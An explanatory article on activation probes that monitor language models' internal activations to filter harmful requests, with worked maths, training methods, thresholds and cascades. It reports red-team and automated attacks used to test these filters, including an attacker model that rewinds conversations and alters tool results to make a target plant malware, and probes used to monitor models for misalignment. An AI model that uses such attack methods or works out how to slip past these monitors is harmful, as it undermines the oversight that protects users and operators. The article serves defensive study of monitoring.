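# Activation probes for content moderation, and the transparency of automated filtering

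## How a classifier inside a language model can filter content

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes while it processes text. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The operator of a model usually wants to keep it from helping with some tasks, such as making a chemical weapon or breaking into a hospital's network. A probe scores each request or answer, and a high score can trigger a refusal or a closer check. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published accounts of probes built for this purpose. Older automated filters remain in use alongside them.

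### From text to activations

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the list for every token and mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "shoot" differs after "the photographer will" and after "the sniper will". These lists are called activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute which token should come next, adds that token to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

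Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper that describes Anthropic's probes, give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, or about 188,000 numbers for every token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call activations "opaque to a human reader" and built a tool that translates them into sentences. Some of those sentences named a user's gender or occupation when it could be inferred from the context, so activations carry much more than the topic of a request.

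### From activations to a score

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The logistic function σ then squeezes the total into a score *p* between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here the x's are the numbers in the activation, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. Training fits the weights and bias to labelled examples and leaves the language model unchanged.

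A simplified example has an activation of only three numbers, and a classifier with weights of (1.2, −0.5, 0.8) and a bias of −1.0. One request produces the activation (2, 1, 0.5). The weighted sum is 2.4 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 2.3, adding the bias gives 1.3, and the logistic function turns 1.3 into a score of 0.79. Another request produces (0.2, 1, 0.5). Only the first number differs, but it has the largest weight, so the total falls to 0.24 − 0.5 + 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.86 and the score falls to 0.30.

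The probe calculates its score from the model's activations, not from particular words, so two requests with no words in common can get the same score. The same word can also raise the score in one sentence and have no effect in another.

Real text yields an activation for every token, so the operator also needs a rule for combining scores. The simplest linear probe in Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages over all tokens at one layer in the middle of the model. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations of all layers and keep a running average while the model writes.

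### Thresholds and errors

The filter flags an item as belonging to a forbidden category if its score is above a threshold that the operator picks. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags a request that scores 0.79 and passes one that scores 0.30. With a threshold of 0.8 it passes both, and with 0.25 it flags both.

A filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items it misses. For a given probe, an operator can usually lower one only by raising the other. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes the same trade-off for software that recognises known images in its *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026). Ofcom expects more false positives, and therefore more human checking, when a company tunes that software to prioritise recall, the share of harmful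 items it catches.

A filter's precision is the share of its flags that are correct. It depends on the false positive and false negative rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is harmful. Suppose a filter with a false positive rate of 0.5% and a false negative rate of 10% receives a million requests. If 1,000 of them are harmful, the filter catches 900 and wrongly flags 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so its precision is about 15%. If 100,000 are harmful, it catches 90,000 and wrongly flags 4,500, so its precision is about 95%. Requests for help with weapons of mass destruction are presumably a tiny part of any chatbot's traffic, so the error rates of a filter for them are little guide to its precision without the base rate.

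### From diagnostic tool to filter

Probes began as a way to look inside networks that recognise images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of such a network to measure how well that layer's numbers predicted the right category. They compared the probes to thermometers and made sure they did not influence the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error rate on validation images fell from 99% at the raw input to 31% at the last of the sixteen blocks measured, and the decline was almost perfectly steady.

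A layer can lose information about a picture but can never add any. Alain and Bengio argued that the network rearranges the information into a form that a simple classifier can use. They illustrated this with a picture of a lion beside a printout of raw computer code for the same lion. The code contains more information, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the picture. Similarly, everything a moderation probe detects about a request was already in the user's words, and the language model has rearranged it into a form the probe can use.

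*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes probes on the final-layer activations of LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The probes reached F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. The paper concludes that safety-relevant information in the activations is already linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide harmful content from harmless content. But these probes had 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on a single activation of that model needs about four thousand, so the scores alone do not show that a flat boundary is enough.

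Cunningham and colleagues provide better evidence on this point, because their probe was linear. They tested it on roughly 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe, which used the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, stopped almost as many successful attacks as a separate classifier that Anthropic built from a full language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the comparison, the researchers set both to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges.

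Probes depend on a single underlying model. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) points out that they inherit that model's biases and gaps, which can mean different error rates for different demographic groups.

By 2025 researchers were testing probes as detectors of misuse and combining them with classifiers that need more compute, according to Cunningham and colleagues' review of earlier work. The two papers on production systems followed in January 2026. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyberattack requests in user-facing versions of Gemini, though their published error rates come from prepared datasets. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and give figures from a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores live conversations without acting on them. Probes have since also been used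 to monitor models' own behaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as the first layer of the company's monitoring of its own models in internal use.

### The other filters

An operator can combine a probe with any of several other filters, which differ in what they read and when they act.

| Filter | What it reads | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | The characters of a text | Before a post appears, or on a chatbot's input or output |
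| Hash matching | A fingerprint of a file | Usually at upload |
| Text classifier | The words of a request, an answer or both | Before, during or after the answer |
| Trained refusal | The conversation, as part of the model's ordinary work | As the model writes |
| Self-assessment | The conversation, through the model that took part in it | After each answer |
| Activation probe | The model's activations | While the model processes the request or writes the answer |

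Keyword lists are the oldest and cheapest filters. TSPA's *Common Automation Models*, an overview from a professional association for people who moderate online services, recommends blocklists for rules that are simple and clear. A list that matches exact strings will block an innocent word that contains a rude one, and users soon learn which spellings get through.

Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) explains that hash matching software converts a harmful image into a digital fingerprint, or hash, and finds copies by checking new uploads against a database of hashes. *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) describes the method's best-known test. After a terrorist streamed the murder of more than 50 people at a mosque in Christchurch in 2019, Facebook added hashes of about 800 versions of the video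 to a database that several companies share. In the first 24 hours, people tried to upload the video at least 1.5 million times, and Facebook automatically blocked about 1.2 million of those attempts. Perceptual hashes, which fingerprint visible or audible features, can still match a copy that has been cropped or watermarked. But hash matching only finds content that somebody has already identified, so it cannot catch a harmful answer that a chatbot has just composed.

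Filtering new text requires a classifier that can classify an item without matching it to an earlier copy. A text classifier is a separate model that takes the words themselves as input. Microsoft runs a group of these classifiers on both the prompts and the answers of the OpenAI models on its Azure service. Microsoft's published default settings set the threshold for hate and violence at "Medium" severity, and the company also uses blocklists.

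A text classifier is expensive to run because a second model has to process everything the first one does. Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost. A probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of their example model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with some 8 billion for a relatively small separate model with four billion parameters. They also found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier agree less closely than those of two text classifiers, so combining a probe with a text classifier helps more than their separate results would suggest.

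Company documents often don't specify which kind of classifier they mean. When Anthropic described the cybersecurity safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it referred to "safety classifiers" that accompany the model and block dangerous uses. This description could apply to either a text classifier or a probe.

Developers also train the model itself to decline harmful requests. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Kleinberg, Mozes and colleagues, 2023) lists this training and content filtering as separate safeguards. A trained refusal has no score or threshold that the operator could adjust, so changing it means changing the model or its instructions. A more practical reason for adding a monitor, according to Kramár and colleagues, is that current training methods do not hold up well enough against determined users.

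Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent method in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. They append a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, and Claude replies with a brief safety assessment of the conversation. At a false positive rate of 1%, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful. The 78% measures agreement between two automated systems, so it doesn't account for harm that both miss. Because the assessment comes after the answer, the method is better suited to review and investigation than to blocking.

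A probe can filter content while the model is still generating it. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), an open-source library for running probes on live models, lets the operator choose between two arrangements. An inline probe runs as a step in generation and can stop a request before the next token. An asynchronous probe runs alongside generation and adds no delay to the answer. The operator can set a time limit for inline probes and decide in advance whether the text goes through or stops if the probe doesn't finish in time.

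### Chatbot conversations and platform posts

The points above about cost apply only if a language model is already processing the text. This is true of a chatbot, and filtering a chatbot's conversations is the use that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have documented.

A social network or review site could also use probes by running each post through a language model and reading the activations, without generating any text. The operator would have to run the model just for the filter, which removes most of the computational advantage, though a single pass can still serve many probes, each for a different rule.

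The closest documented case is at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, which put probes into production in 2025, before either of the January 2026 papers. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) explains how the probes detect personal data, such as names and addresses, in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. The probes run on a smaller "sidecar" model, Llama 3.1 8B, which processes each message in parallel with the model that answers the customer. A further network breaks the sidecar's activations down into simpler features, which the probes use to classify each token. The probes achieved an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when the researchers asked the same small model for its judgement. Goodfire says they cost between a tenth and a five-hundredth as much as large models with comparable accuracy. A platform would need the same machinery to moderate content,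 but Rakuten uses it to protect privacy in messages to its AI agents, not to judge what people may publish.

There appears to be no public account of a platform using activation probes to moderate users' posts. Yelp (2024) described a language model that flags reviews containing hate speech, threats or vulgar language for staff to check, and said it had helped moderators stop more than 23,600 reviews before publication in 2023. According to *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), Meta announced in 2024 that it had begun testing language models trained on its content rules. Neither description mentions probes. Wisniak also found hardly any public information about who uses language models for moderation, so the lack of a published case is only weak evidence that no platform has tried probes.

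## Training a probe to recognise harmful content

To train a probe, the developer writes a policy that separates forbidden from permitted content, then collects and labels texts of both kinds. The developer runs these texts through the language model to obtain activations and adjusts the probe's weights until its scores fit the labels. The language model stays "frozen", or unchanged. Published probes differ mainly in how finely the developer labels the text and how the probe combines the scores of many tokens.

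### From a policy to labelled examples

A usable policy needs to be more specific than a ban on hacking. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe the Iris Cyber Probe, which the company Reflection AI built to detect cyberattack requests to its language model Beam. When preparing examples, they treated writing a security patch as always harmless, stealing credentials as always harmful, and scanning a network as harmful only if the purpose was malicious.

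Some of the training examples for Google DeepMind's probes came from cybersecurity experts, who curated and labelled short attack requests and "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that resemble attacks. One hard negative is a question about how the attackers in the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw. Without such examples, a probe could fit its training data by detecting the topic of computer security instead of the intent to attack. Kramár and colleagues also added ordinary user traffic, with personal information removed, so that the probe would learn not to flag it.

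Language models generate other training examples. Anthropic generates training conversations from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is harmful. A model with ordinary safety training may refuse to write the harmful conversations. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a "helpful-only" version of Claude Sonnet 4, which lacks the usual restraints, to generate conversations about chemical weapons.

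Reflection AI automated the whole process. One model plays an attacker with a goal, such as planting malware on a company's server, and tries to get a second model to carry it out. The attacker can rewind the conversation and try a different approach, or alter the results that the target's tools return. Because the target may refuse, a harmful goal does not always produce a harmful conversation, so the labelling comes afterwards. A language model acting as judge divides each conversation into chunks, one for each distinct request, action or explanation, and works through a fixed graph of policy questions for every chunk. If an answer is unclear, the judge works through more specific questions or follows both branches. The chunk gets a label only if every remaining path leads to the same verdict. Together with data from deployment and outside vendors, this produced 52,387 training conversations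 with 1,041,072 labelled chunks, of which 22% were harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced yes-or-no labels with "soft" ones, scores between 0 and 1 from a text classifier that Anthropic had built from Claude Sonnet 4. The two kinds of label worked about equally well. In either case, a compute-intensive model labels the training data once, before deployment, and the probe learns to approximate those labels with little compute.

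The probe can learn the judge's mistakes too, and these mistakes also distort its measured error rate. Alfano and colleagues looked through chunks of harmful conversations that their probe had flagged but that were labelled harmless. Many appeared to contain harmful content after all, but the published figures count them as false positives.

### Fitting the weights

The developer next runs every labelled text through the frozen model and records the activations. The text can come from any source, including conversations that a different model produced, as some of Reflection AI's were. The recordings take up a lot of memory. Google DeepMind's researchers wanted to cover prompts of up to a million tokens, but the activations did not fit in their processors' memory, and training on them cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. They therefore trained most of their probes only on short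 prompts.

Training needs a measure of how wrong a score is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. For a text with label *y* (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and score *p*, it is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A yes-or-no label makes one of the two terms in the loss zero. If the text is harmful, the loss is −log p, where p is the probe's score. This is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. If the text is harmless, the loss is −log(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is near 0 and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

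The training program uses calculus to find how to change each weight to reduce the loss. For a linear probe, the slope of the loss with respect to weight wᵢ is (p − y)xᵢ, the error in the score times the activation that the weight multiplies. The program moves every weight a small step against its slope and repeats this over the whole dataset.

The three-number probe in the previous section had weights of (1.2, −0.5, 0.8) and a bias of −1.0, and it gave the activation (2, 1, 0.5) a score of 0.79. If that request was harmless, the loss is about 1.5. One step with a step size of 0.1 changes the weights to (1.04, −0.58, 0.76) and the bias to −1.08, and the score drops to 0.69. The first weight changes most because the first activation number is the largest. Kramár and colleagues repeated such steps for 1,000 passes through their training data. They did this from 100 random starting points for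 each design and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation data.

### One label, many tokens

A filter that can interrupt an answer needs a score after every token. But most datasets have only one label per conversation, and the simplest way to train on them is to give each token its conversation's label.

Labelling every point in a conversation by whether the whole conversation is harmful goes wrong when harmless and harmful conversations begin alike. Two people might open with the same question about how pesticides work before one asks how to store them safely and the other asks how to turn them into a weapon. Because the text is the same up to the end of that question, the model's activations are identical there and the probe must give both conversations the same score, p. The combined loss at that point is −log p − log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.5, so training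 pushes the score of an innocent question up to 0.5. More generally, the score that minimises the loss for an opening is the share of training conversations with that opening that later turn harmful.

A filter that acts on every token will also stop an answer after a single stray high score. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways to address these problems.

The first change averages the scores of neighbouring tokens. If zₜ is the weighted sum for token *t*, before the logistic function, then the smoothed value over a window of *m* tokens is

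z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / m

Anthropic used a window of 16 tokens, but this example uses four. If four consecutive tokens have values of −3, −2, 4 and −2, the third token alone gives a score of σ(4) = 0.98, which nearly any threshold would flag. The average of the four is −0.75, which gives a score of σ(−0.75) = 0.32. If the next four tokens all have a value of 4, the average rises to 4 and the score to 0.98, so sustained evidence still triggers the filter, though a few tokens later.

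In live use, Anthropic replaces the window with a running average, sₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)sₜ₋₁, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The program then only has to store one number between tokens, instead of the last 16 values of z.

The second change concerns the loss. Instead of counting every token equally, it multiplies each token's loss by a weight that grows with the token's own smoothed value:

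aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens in the conversation, so the weights add up to 1. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how unequal the weights are, and Anthropic set it to 1. At a very low temperature only the highest-scoring token counts, and at a very high one all tokens count equally.

In a conversation with smoothed values of −4, −4, −4 and 3, the probe rates the first three positions as harmless and the last as harmful. The table gives the loss for each possible label.

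| Label of the conversation | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.03 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 0.78 | 3.04 |

If the conversation is harmful, the probe has behaved well, because its scores stayed low during the opening and rose when the harm appeared. The low scores still add heavily to the loss under equal weights, but add almost nothing under softmax weights. If the conversation is harmless, the probe has raised a false alarm that would have cut off the answer. Equal weights average this error with three correct scores, whereas softmax weights count it almost in full. Weighting tokens by the probe's confidence in either direction would not work, because it would again penalise confident "harmless" scores in the opening of a harmful conversation.

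Cunningham and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together on their collection of attacks by human testers. Each change alone helped the probe stop more attacks, and the two together worked best. When the probe used the activations of all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, and every version with fewer layers did worse.

According to He and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the Anthropic paper, softmax weights can teach a probe to react to individual technical terms, because a few high-scoring positions dominate the loss. Biologists and chemists routinely use such terms for legitimate reasons. He and colleagues instead averaged the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows in a conversation and computed the loss from that average, so one alarming phrase has little effect unless several other windows also score high. For harmless conversations, they added a penalty on uneven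 scores to suppress isolated spikes. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method caught about 36% more harmful conversations than strong earlier probes.

### Attention, maximum and rolling means

The probes that Google DeepMind tested for Gemini classify the user's prompt, not the model's answer, so they can use the full text. They have to combine the values of all its tokens, and prompts to Gemini can be extremely long. A plain average fails on long prompts because the rest of the tokens can outweigh a few with high values. If ten tokens in a prompt of a thousand have a value of 4 and all the others have −2, the average is −1.94 and the prompt's score is 0.13.

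Kramár and colleagues compared several other rules. All of them first use a small neural network to turn each activation into a shorter list of numbers, written yⱼ for token *j*.

An attention probe learns which tokens to pay attention to. It has a list of weights *v* that scores each token for harm, and a further list *q* that rates each token's relevance:

score = Σⱼ aⱼ(v · yⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q · yⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q · yᵢ)

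The dot stands for a weighted sum, as in a linear probe. A full probe has several such pairs of lists, called heads, and adds up their results. In a long text, the relevance weights become diluted. A token with a relevance of 5 counts 148 times as much as one with a relevance of 0. If all the other tokens had a relevance of 0, it would receive 60% of the total weight in a text of 100 tokens, but only about 0.15% in a text of 100,000.

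MultiMax, a design by the Google DeepMind team, drops the relevance weights and takes the highest value of v · yⱼ across all tokens for each head. No amount of harmless text around an attack can lower this maximum. But each additional token could produce a stray high value, which MultiMax does not average with the lower values.

The rolling-mean probe computes an attention-weighted average inside each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages as its score. A short harmful passage can still produce a high score, but a single odd token is less likely to because it is averaged with its neighbours.

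To compare designs, the researchers combined error rates on nine test sets into one figure that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The plain average scored 6.2%, the version of MultiMax trained with its own rule 5.4%, the attention probe 3.5% and the rolling-mean probe 2.6%. A design found by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves programs automatically, scored 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to judge the same prompts, scored 2.0%.

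The linear probe in this comparison used a single layer and averaged over the whole prompt, while Anthropic's uses every layer and a short-term average, so these results do not show that linear probes in general are weak. No design was best on every test set. The attention probe failed mainly on attacks inside very long prompts. When the researchers trained an attention probe on long prompts as well, its error fell to 2.4%, but training cost 22 times as much.

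### The Iris Cyber Probe

Reflection AI's probe, published in November 2026, handles the problem of the shared opening by giving each chunk its own label. A harmless opening therefore counts as harmless even if the conversation later turns into an attack. The softmax weights now apply only within a chunk.

The probe takes the 5,120 activation numbers of one layer of Beam and compresses them to 64. A small recurrent network, called a minGRU, then updates a memory of 128 numbers at every token. Each memory number *h* follows the rule

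hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜcₜ

where cₜ is a new value computed from the current token and gₜ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old value it replaces. Anthropic's running average has the same form, except that its mixing rate is fixed. Here the network computes the rate from each token, so it can learn to keep a suspicious detail in memory across thousands of ordinary tokens. The final score is the logistic function of a weighted sum of the memory. The probe has about 350,000 parameters in total.

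Alfano and colleagues tested the probe on 6,282 recorded sessions, or traces, in which an AI agent used software tools on a user's behalf. Half of these were longer than 19,000 tokens. They compared the probe with simpler probes trained on the same chunks and with text monitors. The text monitors were general-purpose language models that received the policy as an instruction and judged each chunk in one call. The researchers set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of the harmless traces in a validation set. The table shows the results on the test set.

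| Monitor | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful traces caught | Harmless traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe with fixed relevance weights | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% | 6.0% |
| Small neural network without memory | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Text monitor (Kimi K3) | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |

Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the best of three text monitors at this setting. The probe beat it by 20 percentage points at locating harm within a trace, but the two were only 1.5 points apart at the simpler task of deciding whether a trace contains any harm. When the thresholds were tightened to flag at most 1% of harmless validation traces, the gap on the simpler task widened to 15.3 points (80.2% against 64.9%).

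The probe also flagged more harmless chunks than Kimi K3 did. Most of these false alarms occurred in traces that also contained harmful chunks. The probe flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in those traces, compared with 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless traces. Some of these false alarms are probably the labelling mistakes described above. The probe was trained on more than a million verdicts from the same judge that labelled the test set, while Kimi K3 had only the written policy, so part of the probe's advantage may come from matching this judge's interpretation of the policy.

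The researchers trained some recurrent probes on chunk labels and otherwise identical ones on a single label per trace, then compared them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection at low false positive rates. Chunk labels were much better for locating harmful requests (0.90 against 0.64), while trace labels were slightly better for recognising harmful traces as a whole (0.96 against 0.95). An operator that only wants to know which accounts to review could therefore skip labelling chunks, but one that wants to interrupt an attack and let the rest of the session continue would need chunk labels.

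Even with chunk labels, the first flag came within the first harmful chunk in only 56% of the harmful traces. It came earlier in 10%, after that chunk had ended in 28%, and never in 6%.

More training data kept improving performance, with no clear plateau up to a million chunks, and it helped the recurrent probe more than the network without memory. Anthropic's linear probe, however, did not improve when the researchers trained it on more than a quarter of their dataset. The two findings are consistent if simple probes stop benefiting from more data sooner, but the datasets are too different to show whether they do.

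Three further tests used material from outside the main dataset. Of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3, which judged whole sessions, flagged 0.03%. On isolated requests, the text monitors also outperformed the probe at low false positive rates. The last test replayed attacks that an automated attacker had used successfully against Beam. With the probe, the share of all attempts that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks at least one successful attack still went unflagged. The attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe, so these figures are weak evidence of how it would perform against a determined attacker who knows about it.

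### The cost per token

Anthropic estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small text classifier about 8 billion. A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation number, so a probe on all layers of the example model needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations. The text classifier needs roughly two operations for each of its four billion parameters, about 21,000 times as many as the probe. By the same rule of thumb, the Iris Cyber Probe needs around 700,000 operations. In 2025, Anthropic reported that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model they monitored, and added almost no computation.

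Besides doing the probe's arithmetic, a live service has to send it the activations, and if the operator wants to check each token before the user sees it, the token has to wait for its score. Alfano and colleagues measured the slowdown with 64 simultaneous users and Beam running on four graphics processors. When the probe shared one of the four, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had a fifth processor to itself, output fell by only 0.6%, but the operator had to pay for five processors instead of four, and output per processor fell by about a fifth.

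### Why each model needs its own probe

A text classifier can monitor any chatbot, because all chatbots produce text. A probe's weights apply to specific positions in one model's activations, and another model may use those positions for something else. The two requests in the three-number example scored 0.79 and 0.30. If a new model computed the same numbers but stored the first two in the opposite order, the requests would produce (1, 2, 0.5) and (1, 0.2, 0.5). The old probe would score them 0.40 and 0.62, reversing their ranking even though the activations contain the same information.

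Real models show the same effect. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes a test with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, so a probe trained on one can run on the other without modification. The test measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On trivia questions, probes averaged 96.6% on their own model and 48.0% on the other, no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Most pairs of models also differ in size, so a probe trained on one cannot run on the other.

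Researchers have found partial ways around this. In the same paper, the average rose to 94.0% when the probes used a description that both models share, based on how each activation compares with those for 300 reference texts. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that probes transferred reasonably well between two small models of the same family, except on data about programming and human languages, where only retraining restored their accuracy. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) examines transfer using only unlabelled, neutral text from the new model, which would help an operator that has deleted the original training data or never had access to it. The simplest probes transferred best in those tests, matching or beating ones tuned more carefully to the first model. Results from trivia questions and small models may not hold for weapons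 filters on a commercial chatbot, so an operator would need to test a transferred probe again before relying on it.

A probe can still work after smaller changes to a model. He and colleagues tested probes on models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, to converse in a cipher that replaces characters. Probes made for the original models still detected harmful intent in the enciphered conversations, with an AUROC of 98.85%. Fine-tuning starts from the existing parameters, which is probably why the activations kept enough of their old arrangement for the probes to work.

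For a genuinely new model, the developer can reuse the labelled texts but has to run them through the new model, fit new weights and set new thresholds. A change of policy leaves the activations valid but makes some of the labels wrong. The Iris Cyber Probe implements one fixed policy for one model, and its developers hope to build probes that accept a new policy as an instruction, as text monitors already do.

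## Turning a score into a decision

Training determines how a probe ranks requests from least to most suspicious. The operator then sets a threshold, which controls how many requests the filter blocks, and can change it without retraining the probe.

### Setting the threshold

A score of 0.5 means that a request is as likely to be harmful as harmless only if live traffic has the same mix of the two as the training data, and even then it may not. Suppose half of the training examples were harmful and a request scores 0.79. Among training examples with that score, harmful ones outnumber harmless ones by almost four to one. If only one live request in 100,000 is harmful, those odds shrink by a factor of about 100,000, and the request has roughly a 1 in 27,000 chance of being harmful. It would need a score of 0.99999 to be as likely harmful as harmless.

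Operators set thresholds by running the filter on sample texts and counting what it flags. For most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues first fixed the refusal rate at 0.1% of WildChat. With a million conversations, an operator would sort them by score and place the threshold just below the thousandth highest. Nobody has to label the conversations, and the operator knows in advance roughly how many refusals to expect from similar traffic. The share of attacks that the filter misses then depends on the probe's quality.

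Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for flagging ordinary prompts, 5 for missing attacks and 2 for flagging hard negatives, which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They reasoned that real attacks are very rare and that a filter should almost never flag an ordinary prompt but may occasionally flag a hard negative.

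The test results reflect these weights. The probe that the researchers selected for further experiments flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 6.7% of short hard negatives, and it missed 8.6% of short attacks. Hard negatives look like attacks, so they would be flagged more often than ordinary prompts at any threshold. But because false flags on hard negatives have a weight of only 2, the choice of threshold does little to protect the people who send them.

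### When harm is rare

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. At the chosen threshold, the filter catches 95 of these and wrongly flags 0.05% of the other 9,999,900, or about 5,000. Only 95 of about 5,095 flags are correct, a precision of 1.9%.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* the share of harmful items that the filter catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

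precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

Half of the flags are correct when the two terms in the denominator are equal. For that to happen in the invented case, *f* would have to fall to about one in 100,000, close to the base rate. Few classifiers of any kind are that accurate, so most flags for very rare harms are likely to be wrong.

The next table adds two other thresholds for the same filter, again with invented numbers.

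| Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 of 100 | 50,000 (0.5%) | 0.2% |
| Middle | 95 of 100 | 5,000 (0.05%) | 1.9% |
| High | 80 of 100 | 500 (0.005%) | 13.8% |

Lowering the threshold from the middle setting catches four more harmful exchanges but adds 45,000 false flags, or more than 11,000 for each additional catch. Raising it avoids 4,500 false flags but misses 15 more harmful exchanges, or one for every 300 false flags avoided. Whether catching one more harmful exchange justifies 11,000 false flags depends on how much damage that exchange could lead to and on what a flag does to the user. An operator might accept that ratio for a biological weapons filter that only withholds an answer, but probably not for one that closes accounts.

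### Adding a second check

A cascade can remove many of the false flags. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange. The operator sets its threshold low, because a flag at this stage only sends the exchange to a classifier that uses more compute.

Suppose a probe screens the same 10 million exchanges and sends a text classifier 98 of the 100 harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, about 500,000. The classifier flags 95 of the 98 harmful exchanges and one in 500 of the harmless ones it receives, which makes 1,000 false flags. This cascade catches as many harmful exchanges as the single filter did, with a fifth of the false flags, and precision rises to 8.7%. The text classifier processes only a twentieth of the traffic, so it uses about a twentieth of the compute it would need to process everything.

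The text classifier never receives the two harmful exchanges that the probe let through, so no improvement to it can recover them. The harmless exchanges it receives are harder than average to classify because the probe has already flagged them. A text classifier that wrongly flags one in 1,000 ordinary conversations will probably flag a larger share of these. A cascade therefore helps more when its two classifiers make different mistakes, which favours pairing a probe with a text classifier over pairing two text classifiers.

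### Anthropic's production system

Cunningham and colleagues reached their final design in steps. They started with two text classifiers, one that read the user's prompt and one that read the answer without it. They replaced both with a single "exchange classifier" that read the two together. It was harder to get past, but took 50% more compute to run.

Next they put a smaller text classifier, about a third of the size of the main one, in front and set its threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks. It sent about 10% of traffic on to the main classifier. If the main classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, screening uses 0.33 units and the second check uses 0.10 on average. Screening therefore accounts for about 77% of the total, and using a probe for it saves almost all of that compute.

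In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes its answer. If the score passes the screening threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. This happened to about 5.5% of traffic, which brings the cost down to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the previous cascade's. For these exchanges the system calculates a combined score:

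z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The z's are the raw scores before the logistic function is applied. If the probe's raw score is 2 and the text classifier's is −3, the combination is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, which gives a final score of 0.44. If the text classifier's raw score is −1 instead, the combination is 0.65 and the final score is 0.66. The probe screens the traffic and also has slightly more than half of the weight in the final score.

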